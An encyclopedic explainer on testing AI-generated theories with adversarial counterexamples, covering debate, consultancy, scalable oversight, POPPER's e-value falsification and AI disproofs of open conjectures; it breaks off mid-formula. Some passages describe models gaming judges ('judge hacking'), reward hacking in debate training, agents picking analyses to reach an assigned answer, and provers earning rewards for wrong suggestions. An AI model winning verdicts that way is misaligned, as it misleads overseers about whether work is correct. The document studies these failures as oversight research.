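# Testing AI-produced theories with adversarial counterexamples

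## What is a counterexample test of a model's theory?

A counterexample test checks a general claim by looking for a case where it fails. Philosophers and mathematicians have long tested each other's ideas this way, and AI researchers now use the same procedure with language models. One model produces a theory, definition, proof or program, and a second model, or another copy of the first, searches for counterexamples.

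In a single round, the *proposer* states the claim, and the *critic* searches for a counterexample or some other flaw and submits the best candidate. A *judge*, which may be a person, a program or a third model, then decides whether the objection succeeds. If it does, the proposer drops or repairs the claim; otherwise the claim stays, at least until the critic's next attempt. Some papers call the proposer the generator, prover or Alice, and the critic the attacker, verifier or Bob.

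Counterexample tests are attractive for AI-produced work because a refutation can be far easier to check than the claim. For example, one number that violates a conjecture about all whole numbers disproves it, even if nobody can follow the search that produced the conjecture.

### The definition, and an example

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats a claim as a statement that every x satisfying a set of conditions H also satisfies a proposition P. A counterexample is an x that satisfies H but not P. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the false conjecture that every continuous function is differentiable, which means roughly that an unbroken curve has a definite slope at every point. The absolute value function |x| is a counterexample because it is continuous but has a corner at zero, where it has no slope.

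Under this definition, the judge must check that the case meets the theory's conditions, which is easy to forget, and that the theory's conclusion is false for that case. Suppose a proposer claims that whenever two whole numbers a and b both divide n, their product ab also divides n. The critic offers a = 4, b = 6, n = 12. Both 4 and 6 divide 12, but their product, 24, does not, so the judge accepts the counterexample. The proposer then adds an exception for cases where a and b are both even. In the second round, the critic offers a = 3, b = 9, n = 9. Both numbers divide 9 and neither is even, so the exception doesn't apply, but their product, 27, does not divide 9.

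The exception for even numbers was a *shallow fix*, a repair that handles the case just raised but leaves the cause of the error in place. The error occurs because a and b can share a factor, which the product counts twice. The proposer now requires that a and b have no common factor above 1, which makes the claim a theorem. A critic can still object with a = 4, b = 15, n = 30, since 60 does not divide 30. But 4 does not divide 30 either, so the case doesn't meet the claim's conditions. A judge who looked only at the conclusion would raise a *false alarm* by upholding this objection against a correct claim, and the proposer would then revise it unnecessarily. The two rounds did not prove the final version, though a short proof does. If the critic had run out of ideas after the first round, the incorrect version would have been left unchanged.

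Definitions fit the same scheme if one reads them as two general claims, that everything that meets the definition falls under the concept and that everything under the concept meets the definition. A counterexample can show that a definition is too broad or too narrow. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models attack definitions of everyday concepts, such as "A game is an activity done for fun." One model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who is not enjoying the evening. Poker is still a game, so the definition is too narrow. Claims about tendencies fit less well. One healthy ninety-year-old smoker does not refute the claim that smoking shortens lives on average, and a critic would need data about a whole population to do so.

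### Filters, repair loops and training games

Systems differ in what follows a successful attack, and a result about one design does not automatically carry over to another.

A *filter* discards the refuted claim. *AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) describes a pipeline in which an optimisation program, rather than a language model, conjectures inequalities between numerical properties of graphs (networks of points and lines). The pipeline tests each conjecture against about 348,000 stored graphs, then runs search algorithms that try to build a graph violating it. Language models attempt to prove only the conjectures that survive several rounds. Nobody repairs the refuted conjectures, but the pipeline adds each graph that refuted one to the table from which the program generates its next batch, so later conjectures must hold for that graph.

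A *repair loop* revises a claim in response to counterexamples instead of discarding it. In Drucker and Mahowald's chains, one model instance writes a counterexample to the current definition, another revises the definition, and the cycle repeats. The instructions forbid the repairer to switch to a different concept, trivialise the definition or merely list exceptions. The judge rates the counterexamples only after the loop, which matters for interpreting the results because the repairer works on every objection, whether or not it is sound.

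In a *training game*, winning and losing change the models that play. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a proposer solve a mathematics problem and a critic attack the solution, after which a weaker model voted eight times on whether the proposer should win. The proposer's reward r was its share of the votes and the critic's was 1 − r, so a 6–2 verdict for the proposer gave rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, then adjusted the single model that played both roles, but not the judge. Such a game produces a changed model, and any particular claim that survives along the way is incidental.

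### Attacking a conclusion or a step

A critic can give a counterexample to a claim or to one step of the reasoning behind it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called the first kind "global" and the second "local". Refuting a step doesn't show that the claim is false. For example, a pupil might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes to get 1/4. The answer is right, but the rule is wrong, because crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4 and the correct value is 1/2.

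The same caution applies to the critic's own work. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) evaluates models on research-level mathematical conjectures. Its judge treats the derivation accompanying a proposed counterexample as untrusted and recomputes the decisive quantities from the original definitions. A mistake in the derivation does not by itself invalidate the counterexample, because the object may still disprove the conjecture.

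A dispute about a conclusion can sometimes be narrowed to a dispute about one small step. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) gave the example of counting the primes below some enormous number. Alice, the proposer, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and Bob, the critic, identifies a false one. Alice then splits that half, Bob identifies a false quarter, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. A range of a million numbers takes about twenty splits, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test one number. This assumes that Bob can tell which count is false at each split.

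In Kenton and colleagues' training game, the critic may attack any part of the solution, but the judge rules on whether the final answer is correct, not on individual steps.

### What can serve as judge

Where the subject allows it, the most reliable way to check a counterexample is with a proof checker. Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small trusted program, checks each proof down to the axioms. Li and colleagues require a model to propose a counterexample and then prove formally that it is one, so Lean can accept or reject the result with no human involved. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) addresses that problem with a separate "refuter" agent, which starts by assuming that a proposed statement is false, vacuous or wrongly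 scoped, and where possible writes its counterexample as runnable Lean code. A coordinating agent reruns the code before it changes anything.

Running a program can also show whether a counterexample works. Sinha and colleagues gave models incorrect solutions to programming-contest problems and asked for an input on which each solution fails. A script checks H, that the input obeys the problem's constraints. The suspect program and a correct one then run on the input, and if their outputs differ, P has failed. In the empirical sciences the test is an experiment, which is slower and noisier and usually needs some interpretation.

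These judges apply to fewer problems than one might hope. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open conjectures, the vast majority of open mathematical problems call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program could check. Outside mathematics and code, there is often no mechanical check, so the judge has to be a person or another model. The model judge in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* can return "inconclusive" as well as "verified" or "invalid", a sensible option that many set-ups lack.

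The choice of judge probably matters most in building such a test, because everything else in the loop depends on the judge's verdicts. Drucker and Mahowald had five people and Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, rate the same 60 counterexamples. The people accepted 32% on average and the model accepted 60%, so changing only the judge nearly doubled the number of "refutations". In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a person and the model, the person rejected the counterexample and the model accepted it. Opus had also written the counterexamples, which may account for part of the gap, and pairs of human raters agreed with each other on only 57% to 78% of the items. Still, much of the work in a repair loop that relied on the model's verdicts would go to objections that most of these readers would have rejected. In a training game, a model may also learn to win verdicts by exploiting the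 judge's weaknesses instead of by being right, which is called *judge hacking*.

Noticing any of this requires *ground truth*, the right answer as established outside the loop by a proof checker, a program run, an answer key or an experiment. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses separate symbols for the verdict and the truth. The proposer offers a label ŷ, the verifier settles on a label ỹ, and the proposer loses a point whenever the two differ. The quality of the whole run depends on the number of mistakes about y, the true label. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key but deliberately kept it out of the training rewards, using it only to measure how well the judge was doing. They reasoned that anyone who had such labels would simply train on them, so a fair experiment on oversight has to train without them.

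### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Much of the research on critics and judges belongs to *scalable oversight*, the study of methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not check unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined the problem in terms of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A 2016 definition focused on making good use of limited human attention during training. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the two definitions and reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

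*Debate* is a protocol in which two models argue before a judge who may be weaker than either. In some versions, each debater receives an answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a proposer-critic version, in which the proposer defends its own answer and the critic decides whether to agree. Researchers also use "debate" for groups of models that discuss a question and take a majority vote, with no judge to weigh the arguments.

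In *consultancy*, the comparison condition for debate, one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and they doubled the length limits so that the judge read as much per round as in a debate. Elasky and colleagues prefer an "open" consultancy, in which the model defends the answer it actually gave, because forcing it to argue for a falsehood makes the comparison artificially weak. That complaint seems fair, and it means that a reported advantage for debate depends partly on which form of consultancy debate was compared with. Consultancy is also the everyday case. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge.

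### Where the idea comes from

The oldest precedent for this kind of test is Socrates' questioning. He required a definition to cover every case, exclude everything else and explain why the cases belong together, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*. In a passage of Plato's *Republic* reproduced by the digital library Perseids, he tests the idea that justice is telling the truth and returning what one has received. He supposes that a friend lends you weapons, goes mad and asks for them back. Cephalus, whom he is questioning, concedes that returning them would not be just. In the shorter dialogues, too, the judge is the person being questioned, not the audience. Scholars have long wondered how this method could produce a firm result from premises that rest only on that person's agreement.

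Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) that every genuine test of a theory is an attempt to refute it. A single observation can contradict a universal law, but no number of observations can verify one. Popper admired Einstein's theory of gravitation because it predicted that starlight would bend near the sun, an effect that the 1919 eclipse observations could have failed to show. He also insisted on setting the criteria for refutation beforehand, since a theory's supporters can otherwise reinterpret any awkward result. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this rule to agents. Before an agent changes anything or gathers new evidence, the model writes down what the action should accomplish and then lists ways that prediction could fail. When models list and check doubts in the same step, they tend to raise only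 doubts that look easy to resolve.

Computer scientists developed the same loop for writing programs automatically, in a method called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS). In the original form, as *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) describes it, a programmer supplies a partial program, the "sketch", and a synthesizer fills it in. As *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) explains, the synthesizer first finds a program that meets the specification on a small set of inputs. A verifier then checks whether any input makes the program violate the specification. If one does, it is added to the set and the synthesizer tries again. If none does, the loop stops. Passing this check proves the program correct only because the verifier covers every possible input. Some versions of CEGIS use weaker verifiers that cannot certify correctness, and a language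 model acting as critic has the same limitation. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) applies the method to coding agents, where each accepted counterexample records a rule that later repairs must preserve.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues brought the adversarial idea into AI safety. In their proposal, two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. For example, when the agents are asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of the passport, because each agent has a reason to raise whatever would weaken the other's answer.

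The paper makes this point more precise with an analogy from complexity theory. Let H(q, x) now stand for a fast judge's verdict on question q, given an answer x. A judge who sees only Alice's answer can handle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x)". If Bob can give one reply y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y)", so Alice wins only if her answer withstands every possible reply. With enough further turns, perfect players could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy, since real models are not perfect players and people are not fast, error-free judges. The scheme depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treated whether this holds in any particular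 setting as a question for experiment.

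## How much does surviving criticism show?

Popper argued that passing tests can *corroborate* a theory but can never make it probable. In his view, we can only assess which tests the theory has withstood, and their difficulty matters more than their number. People have seen a great many black crows, yet Popper judged "all crows are black" less well corroborated than Millikan's value for the charge of the electron, which has fewer observations behind it but is far easier to prove wrong.

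Popper kept corroboration apart from probability because a precise theory can be better corroborated than a vague one but is less probable. It rules out more, so it has more ways to fail and gains more corroboration by passing tests. It is less probable because a claim can never be more probable than a weaker claim that follows from it. Whatever the evidence, "this drug lowers blood pressure by 8 to 10 points" cannot be more probable than "this drug lowers blood pressure". Choosing theories only for their probability would therefore favour vague ones. A loop that rewarded survival alone would favour them too, because they are hard to refute.

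### Severity and the Bayesian reply

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo thinks Popper left out the most important step, which is showing that tests can expose errors. Until someone shows this, Mayo (2006) objected, there is no use in calling well-corroborated theories the rational choice. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The hypothesis must agree with the data, and if it were false, it would very probably not have passed the test so well. Mayo calls a test that meets the second condition *severe*.

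A test's severity depends on which errors it can detect. Some readers take Popper to ask only for a sincere attempt at refutation, but Mayo replies that sincerity isn't enough. By the same reasoning, telling a critic model to be ruthless doesn't make its test severe. If the critic would have passed the theory even if the theory were false, its approval isn't evidence for the theory. For the same reason, a repaired theory gains no support from handling the counterexample that prompted the repair. The repairer wrote the new version to fit that case, so it would fit even if it were false.

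Bayesians, unlike Popper and Mayo, assign probabilities to theories. They measure evidence by the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the result if the theory is true divided by its probability if a rival is true. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, agree that severity matters but explain it through the theory's predictions. A specific, risky prediction raises the amount of evidence one can expect from a test, and they think Mayo's account neglects this.

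Mayo objects that the Bayes factor is the same whether someone stated the hypothesis in advance or constructed it afterwards to fit the data. She also objects that it compares a hypothesis with only one rival, which may be a poor one. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so relative to that rival it gives infinitely strong support to "90% of swans are white". But nobody has checked whether the true figure is 30%. When two models propose competing theories and one is refuted, the other is in much the same position as the 90% claim.

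### The odds after k rounds

The Bayesian account does give a usable formula. Let s be the chance that a round refutes a false theory, and f the chance that it wrongly refutes a true one. Suppose that the rounds are independent and that nobody changes the theory between them. A true theory then survives k rounds with probability (1 − f)^k and a false one with probability (1 − s)^k. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the theory is true are multiplied by the ratio of the two:

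odds after k rounds = odds before × ((1 − f)/(1 − s))^k

With a fairly weak critic (s = 0.3 and f = 0.05), each round a theory survives multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.95/0.7, or about 1.36. Five rounds multiply the odds by 4.6, so a theory that started at even odds is then about 82% likely to be true.

The chance that five such rounds would have refuted a false theory is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. This is the figure that matters to Mayo, and it stays at 83% however implausible the theory was to begin with. The Bayesian figure doesn't. If only one in ten of the proposer's theories is true, surviving five rounds brings a theory to just 34%. (Strictly, 83% is the test's *power*. Severity also depends on how well the theory passed, though with a bare pass-or-fail verdict the two coincide. The reviewer in The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* admits to having confused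 them.)

The disagreement is clearer when the proposer selects which theories to report. Suppose a proposer submits twenty unrelated false theories and reports only those that survive five rounds. The chance that at least one survives is about 97%. For Mayo, this ruins the test, because the whole procedure almost always produces a survivor. A Bayesian can answer that the discarded theories don't change how much surviving five rounds supports a particular theory, and that the proposer's poor record belongs in the prior odds. On either view, anyone assessing a survivor needs to know about the other nineteen theories.

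Setting f to zero would be a mistake, even in the natural sciences. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) imagined radio astronomers whose measurements of a distant planetary system contradict the accepted theory of gravity, but the fault might lie in the theory of radio-optics behind the measurements. Scientists rejected and later revived another of his examples, Prout's theory that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. With language models as judges, wrongly accepted objections may be much more common than one in twenty.

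### Blind spots, and when to stop

The formula assumes that the critic has some chance of refuting every false theory. Suppose instead that a share b of false theories lies in the critic's *blind spot*, meaning that it can't refute them in any number of rounds. A false theory then survives k rounds with probability b + (1 − b)(1 − s)^k. The table compares b = 0 with b = 0.2, keeping s = 0.3, f = 0.05 and even prior odds.

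| Rounds survived | Chance the theory is true, no blind spot | Chance the theory is true, 20% blind spot | Share of true theories that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 95% |
| 5 | 82% | 70% | 77% |
| 9 | 94% | 73% | 63% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 64% | 36% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 28% | 8% |

With the blind spot, confidence in a surviving theory peaks at nine rounds and then falls. If the critic starts with 100 true and 100 false theories, after fifty rounds it has removed every false theory it can detect, but the 20 in its blind spot remain. False alarms have cut the true theories to about 8, so most of the survivors are false.

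Another round of criticism helps only while it refutes a larger share of the surviving false theories than of the true ones. The first round refutes 24% of the false theories. The ninth refutes 5.6% of those that remain, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5%, and the tenth would refute only 4.2%.

Nine is not a general recommendation, since the model is crude and nobody knows these rates in advance. Some errors are harder to spot than others, so the false theories left after a few rounds are probably the difficult ones, and later rounds would catch fewer than 30% of them. False alarms may also cluster on true theories that the judge tends to misread, and the losses would then level off. The calculation also applies only to a filter. A repair loop changes the theory, so the rounds that an earlier version survived count for the new version only if they would have exposed its errors too.

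Checking each refutation before acting on it lowers f, which delays and slows the decline, though only f = 0 would prevent it. These checks don't reduce the blind spot. Even with no false alarms, surviving criticism can multiply a theory's odds by at most 1/b, which is 5 here, so a theory that starts at even odds cannot exceed 83%.

Getting past that limit requires a critic with different weaknesses. Suppose a second critic has the same rates but an independent blind spot, so only 4% of false theories escape both. A theory that survives five rounds with each is about 84% likely to be true, compared with 73% after ten rounds with one critic. A copy of the first critic would add nothing beyond the extra rounds, and a copy of the proposer may well miss the errors the proposer made. Two different language models are also unlikely to be fully independent, because they learned from much of the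 same text. A program that runs the claim, or an experiment, is more likely to have different blind spots.

### POPPER and e-values

The survival formula requires s and f, which are usually unknown. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a different approach, a system called POPPER that is designed to keep the chance of accepting a false hypothesis below a level α that the user sets in advance, such as 10%.

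Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the *null hypothesis* (that the supposed relation does not exist) rather than the hypothesis itself. For the hypothesis "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (an immune signalling protein), the null is that ZAP70 has no such role. POPPER accepts the hypothesis once it has enough evidence against the null, and a test that finds no such evidence only reduces the total.

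Each test produces a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null were true. P-values are awkward to combine when each test depends on earlier results and the tester can stop at any time, so POPPER converts them into *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. It is like the payout on a £1 bet against the null. If the null is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so the chance of a payout of £10 or more is at most one in ten. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses Markov's inequality to derive the general rule that rejecting the null when e ≥ 1/α keeps the chance of a wrong rejection at or below α.

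The formula for converting a p-value to an e-value is e = κp^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, a p-value under the null is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of e is then exactly 1. With κ = 0.5 the formula becomes e = 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 1 gives 0.5, and e reaches 10 only when the p-value falls to 0.0025.

POPPER multiplies the e-values together, like a gambler who stakes all the winnings on the next bet. If every bet is fair given what has happened so far, the gambler's expected total is never more than the original £1, however the gambler decides when to stop. POPPER can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 1/α and still stay within its error limit.

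A run goes as follows:

1. A design agent reads the hypothesis, the results of earlier tests and a description of the available data tables, but not the data. It proposes a narrower null to test, for example that ZAP70 expression does not correlate with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues.
2. Another model scores how strongly the main null implies this narrower one. If the score is too low, the design agent has to propose a different test.
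3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis code and reports a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value and updates the product. It accepts the hypothesis if the product has reached 1/α, and otherwise starts another round until it has used up its budget of tests.

In the ZAP70 run, the first test gave a p-value of 1.0 and a running total of 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth gave 0.00047, and the reported total reached 30.78, well past the threshold of 10. (These figures fit κ = 0.5 if the failed third test also halved the total.)

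### How well POPPER did

Huang and colleagues used 86 hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, which draws on peer-reviewed research in six fields, and two sets of claims that a gene regulates an immune protein, either IL-2 or interferon-gamma. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data, which destroys any relation between them. They compared POPPER with a version without a relevance check and one that combined p-values by the older Fisher's method, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an α of 10%.

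| Method | False hypotheses accepted (DiscoveryBench / IL-2 / interferon-gamma) | True hypotheses accepted (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 8.2% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 58.0% / 59.1% |
| No relevance check | 13.4% / 34.0% / 30.0% | 61.0% / 89.7% / 71.7% |
| Fisher's method | 31.1% / 26.4% / 17.3% | 74.1% / 80.0% / 65.0% |

POPPER's error rate stayed at or near its limit, and both changes raised it. The choice of model mattered even more. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false IL-2 hypotheses. The statistical method was the same, but it relied on the model to design relevant tests and calculate valid p-values.

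The team also gave 18 of the IL-2 tasks to nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians. POPPER's error rate and power were similar to theirs, and it worked 9.7 times faster. But nine true and nine false hypotheses are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in accuracy.

Even with a 10% error limit, the share of accepted hypotheses that are true depends on how many were true to begin with. On the IL-2 set, POPPER accepted true hypotheses about seven times as often as false ones. At that rate, if half the hypotheses tested are true, about 88% of those accepted will be true. If only one in ten is true, that share falls to about 44%. Huang and colleagues note that if every hypothesis given to POPPER is false, every discovery it makes will be false too. They suggest stricter thresholds for anyone testing many hypotheses at once.

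### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires three assumptions. First, if the main null is true, every narrower null must also be true. Second, each e-value must be valid given everything the agents have already seen, so the agents cannot choose a test by looking at its data, and their training must be independent of the data. Third, the decision to stop can depend only on data already used.

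A language model enforces the first assumption somewhat leniently. It rated about 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, while human raters passed 77%. The training condition is hard to verify because the biological data come from public databases that may be described in a model's training data. In a review of 128 failed runs, the most common problem was misinterpreting a p-value, which accounted for 35.9% of failures. In one false positive, the agent counted a strong genetic signal for RAB39A in neutrophils as evidence that the gene regulates IL-2, although neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, may not produce IL-2 at all.

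Shuffling the data also makes for a fairly easy test, because nothing in a shuffled table is related to anything else. In real data, two quantities often move together because a third affects both, so a hypothesis that one regulates the other can be false even though the correlation is real. In the survival model, a critic that misses an error only leaves the theory standing. The effect here is worse, because each further test can find the same misleading correlation and add to the evidence for a false hypothesis.

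In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) make the related objection that POPPER has only analysed existing datasets and never run a physical experiment. They gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite instructions. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855. POPPER's formula with κ = 0.5 would turn the first p-value into an e-value of about 20, enough to accept the hypothesis after a single test. E-values protect against ending the testing when the results look favourable, but they can't correct a p-value from an analysis the agent chose to suit the answer.

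Fa and Culjak still see POPPER as evidence that agents can do useful adversarial work. They argue that if agents make it very easy to produce analyses, they also make it very easy to attempt refutations, and that every result should come with the best attempt to refute it. They want the same effort to go into designing new experiments that could distinguish between competing explanations.

### Work since POPPER

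*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a loop that revises a hypothesis after each analysis, for up to T steps. To control errors, the loop accepts a version only if its p-value is below the usual threshold divided by T, a standard adjustment called the Bonferroni correction. With a threshold of 0.05 and five steps, a version needs a p-value below 0.01. The correction accounts for the versions the loop tested, but not for alternative analyses that an agent tried within a step and did not report.

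*When Should Agents Remember* (2026) applies falsification to what an agent learns from its own experience. The agent adopts a lesson temporarily and tests whether it helps on the intended tasks, how often it fails and whether it harms performance elsewhere. It keeps the lesson only if statistical bounds put the failure rate below a set limit and the other two results are acceptable. Because a single failure need not eliminate a useful lesson, this rule is less vulnerable to false alarms than one that discards a theory at the first objection.

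Other work focuses on the p-values themselves. *Fisher-R1* (2026) trains agents to test hypotheses and checks their answers against a hidden key. An agent is given a scientific question and a dataset, and must choose the statistical method, run the analysis and report a p-value and a decision. This approach addresses POPPER's most common failure more directly than a better way of combining p-values would.

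Many research agents still lack basic safeguards. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the steps they most often skip include checking that a study is large enough to detect the effect, choosing the main comparison in advance and disclosing every test attempted. Without the full list of tests, a reader can't tell whether a reported success was the only attempt or the best of twenty. Independent checks for confounding, where a third factor explains the result, are almost absent.

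## Can models find real counterexamples, and how are these checked?

Surviving criticism supports a theory more when the critic often refutes false claims and rarely objects to true ones. Researchers have measured both rates for language models, though seldom in the same experiment. In early 2025, the best models usually failed to find a counterexample even when told that one existed. By December 2026, models had disproved several conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. But some models in 2026 still objected to correct mathematics that routine algebra would have confirmed.

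### Breaking programs

Sinha and colleagues took the incorrect programs for their benchmark, REFUTE, from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. For each program, people have already found an input that makes it fail. The model has to write code that generates such an input, which lets it build larger and more intricate cases than it could type out. A script then compares the program's output with that of a correct solution, which the model can't see.

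In one example, a program has to pack a bag with the most valuable set of items it can carry. The program always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram. Suppose the bag holds 9 kg, and the available items are one that is worth $8 and weighs 7 kg, and three that are each worth $3 and weigh 3 kg. The program takes the $8 item and has no room for anything else. The three smaller items fit exactly and are worth $9 together, so this input is a counterexample.

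The best model of the time, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, found counterexamples to fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs, even though it could run code and see the results. Judging by its Codeforces rating, it could have solved up to 48% of the problems those programs were meant to solve. The comparison is rough, because the 48% is an estimate and the mistakes in the programs are subtle. Not knowing the solution was only part of the difficulty, since even o3-mini still struggled when Sinha and colleagues showed it a correct program.

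People often break programs by trying random inputs, guided by a hunch about where the program is weak. Models rarely tried this. Most did worse when Sinha and colleagues told them to use random search, although it broke a further 6% of programs that the other attempts had not broken.

Surviving an attack from a critic this weak is only slight evidence that a program is correct. If the critic catches 9% of incorrect programs and never rejects a correct one, surviving one attack multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/0.91, or about 1.1. A program that was 50% likely to be correct before the attack is then about 52% likely to be correct.

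Models have since become much better at writing code, but their ability to find faults lagged behind. According to *VIBEPASS*, a 2026 benchmark from Salesforce, models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 routinely scored above 90% on standard coding tests, while frontier models still struggled to find and fix subtle bugs. Newer models have replaced all three.

### Training a model to disprove

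This weakness may come partly from too little training on counterexamples. Li and colleagues point out that most training data for mathematical reasoning is proofs, and that the only existing collection of counterexample problems had 1,216 entries. They made more problems by removing a condition from proven theorems.

If a theorem states that H₁ and H₂ together imply C, removing H₁ leaves the task of finding an x for which H₂ is true and C is false. For example, if the condition about common factors were removed from the earlier theorem about ab dividing n, the model would have to find numbers such as a = 4, b = 6 and n = 12. Li and colleagues removed conditions from about 322,000 theorems, many of them intermediate steps from proofs that models had written, and obtained about 575,000 problems. Some of these have no solution, because a theorem can be true without the removed condition even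 if its proof uses it.

In training, one model proposes a counterexample and another tries to prove in Lean that it works. Both then learn from the successful attempts. On hard problems nearly every attempt fails, which leaves the models almost nothing to learn from, so Li and colleagues added a smaller reward for a Lean proof that the candidate violates the removed condition. Any real counterexample must violate that condition, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. This proof earns 0.2, and a proof that the candidate is a counterexample earns 0.8. For example, 4, 6 and 24 is not a counterexample, because 4 × 6 = 24 divides 24, but it can still earn 0.2 because 4 and 6 share the factor 2. With both rewards, the models solved about 49% of the validation problems on the first attempt, compared with 43% with the main reward alone.

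Li and colleagues then tested the trained models on three new benchmarks. One consists of counterexample problems from textbooks. The other two, which are closer to a critic's work, involve false steps in attempted proofs and faulty translations of correct theorems into Lean. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Problems | Best existing model, one attempt | Trained models, one attempt | Trained models, nine attempts |
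|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook counterexamples | 1,058 | 127 | 222 | 302 |
| Steps in attempted proofs | about 3,000 | 144 | 213 | 295 |
| Translations into Lean | about 3,000 | 111 | 174 | 313 |

The improvement is large, but the trained models still solved only about a fifth of the textbook problems on the first attempt. Some of the benchmark problems are faulty, so a perfect score may be impossible. A failure can also mean that the model found a counterexample but couldn't write the Lean proof. The general-purpose models in the comparison did worse than the specialised provers on the textbook problems. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 61 on the first attempt.

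The two trained models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The model that proposed counterexamples often made mistakes in simple calculations, and the model that wrote the proofs often ignored the proposed counterexample. Lean accepts a proof that uses a different example, because the formal statement only requires that one exists, so the proposing model can earn a reward for a wrong suggestion. Any counterexample to a training problem must also violate the removed condition, which gives the models a hint about where to look that someone attacking an open conjecture doesn't have.

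### Disproofs of open conjectures

In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946 and concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A week later, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more conjectures disproved in late July: the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, after 30 years, and the Maxwell conjecture, after 153.

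The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, was disproved in the same month. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn n numbers into n other numbers using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog What's new, explains that a map can be undone near any point where the determinant isn't zero. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

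On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

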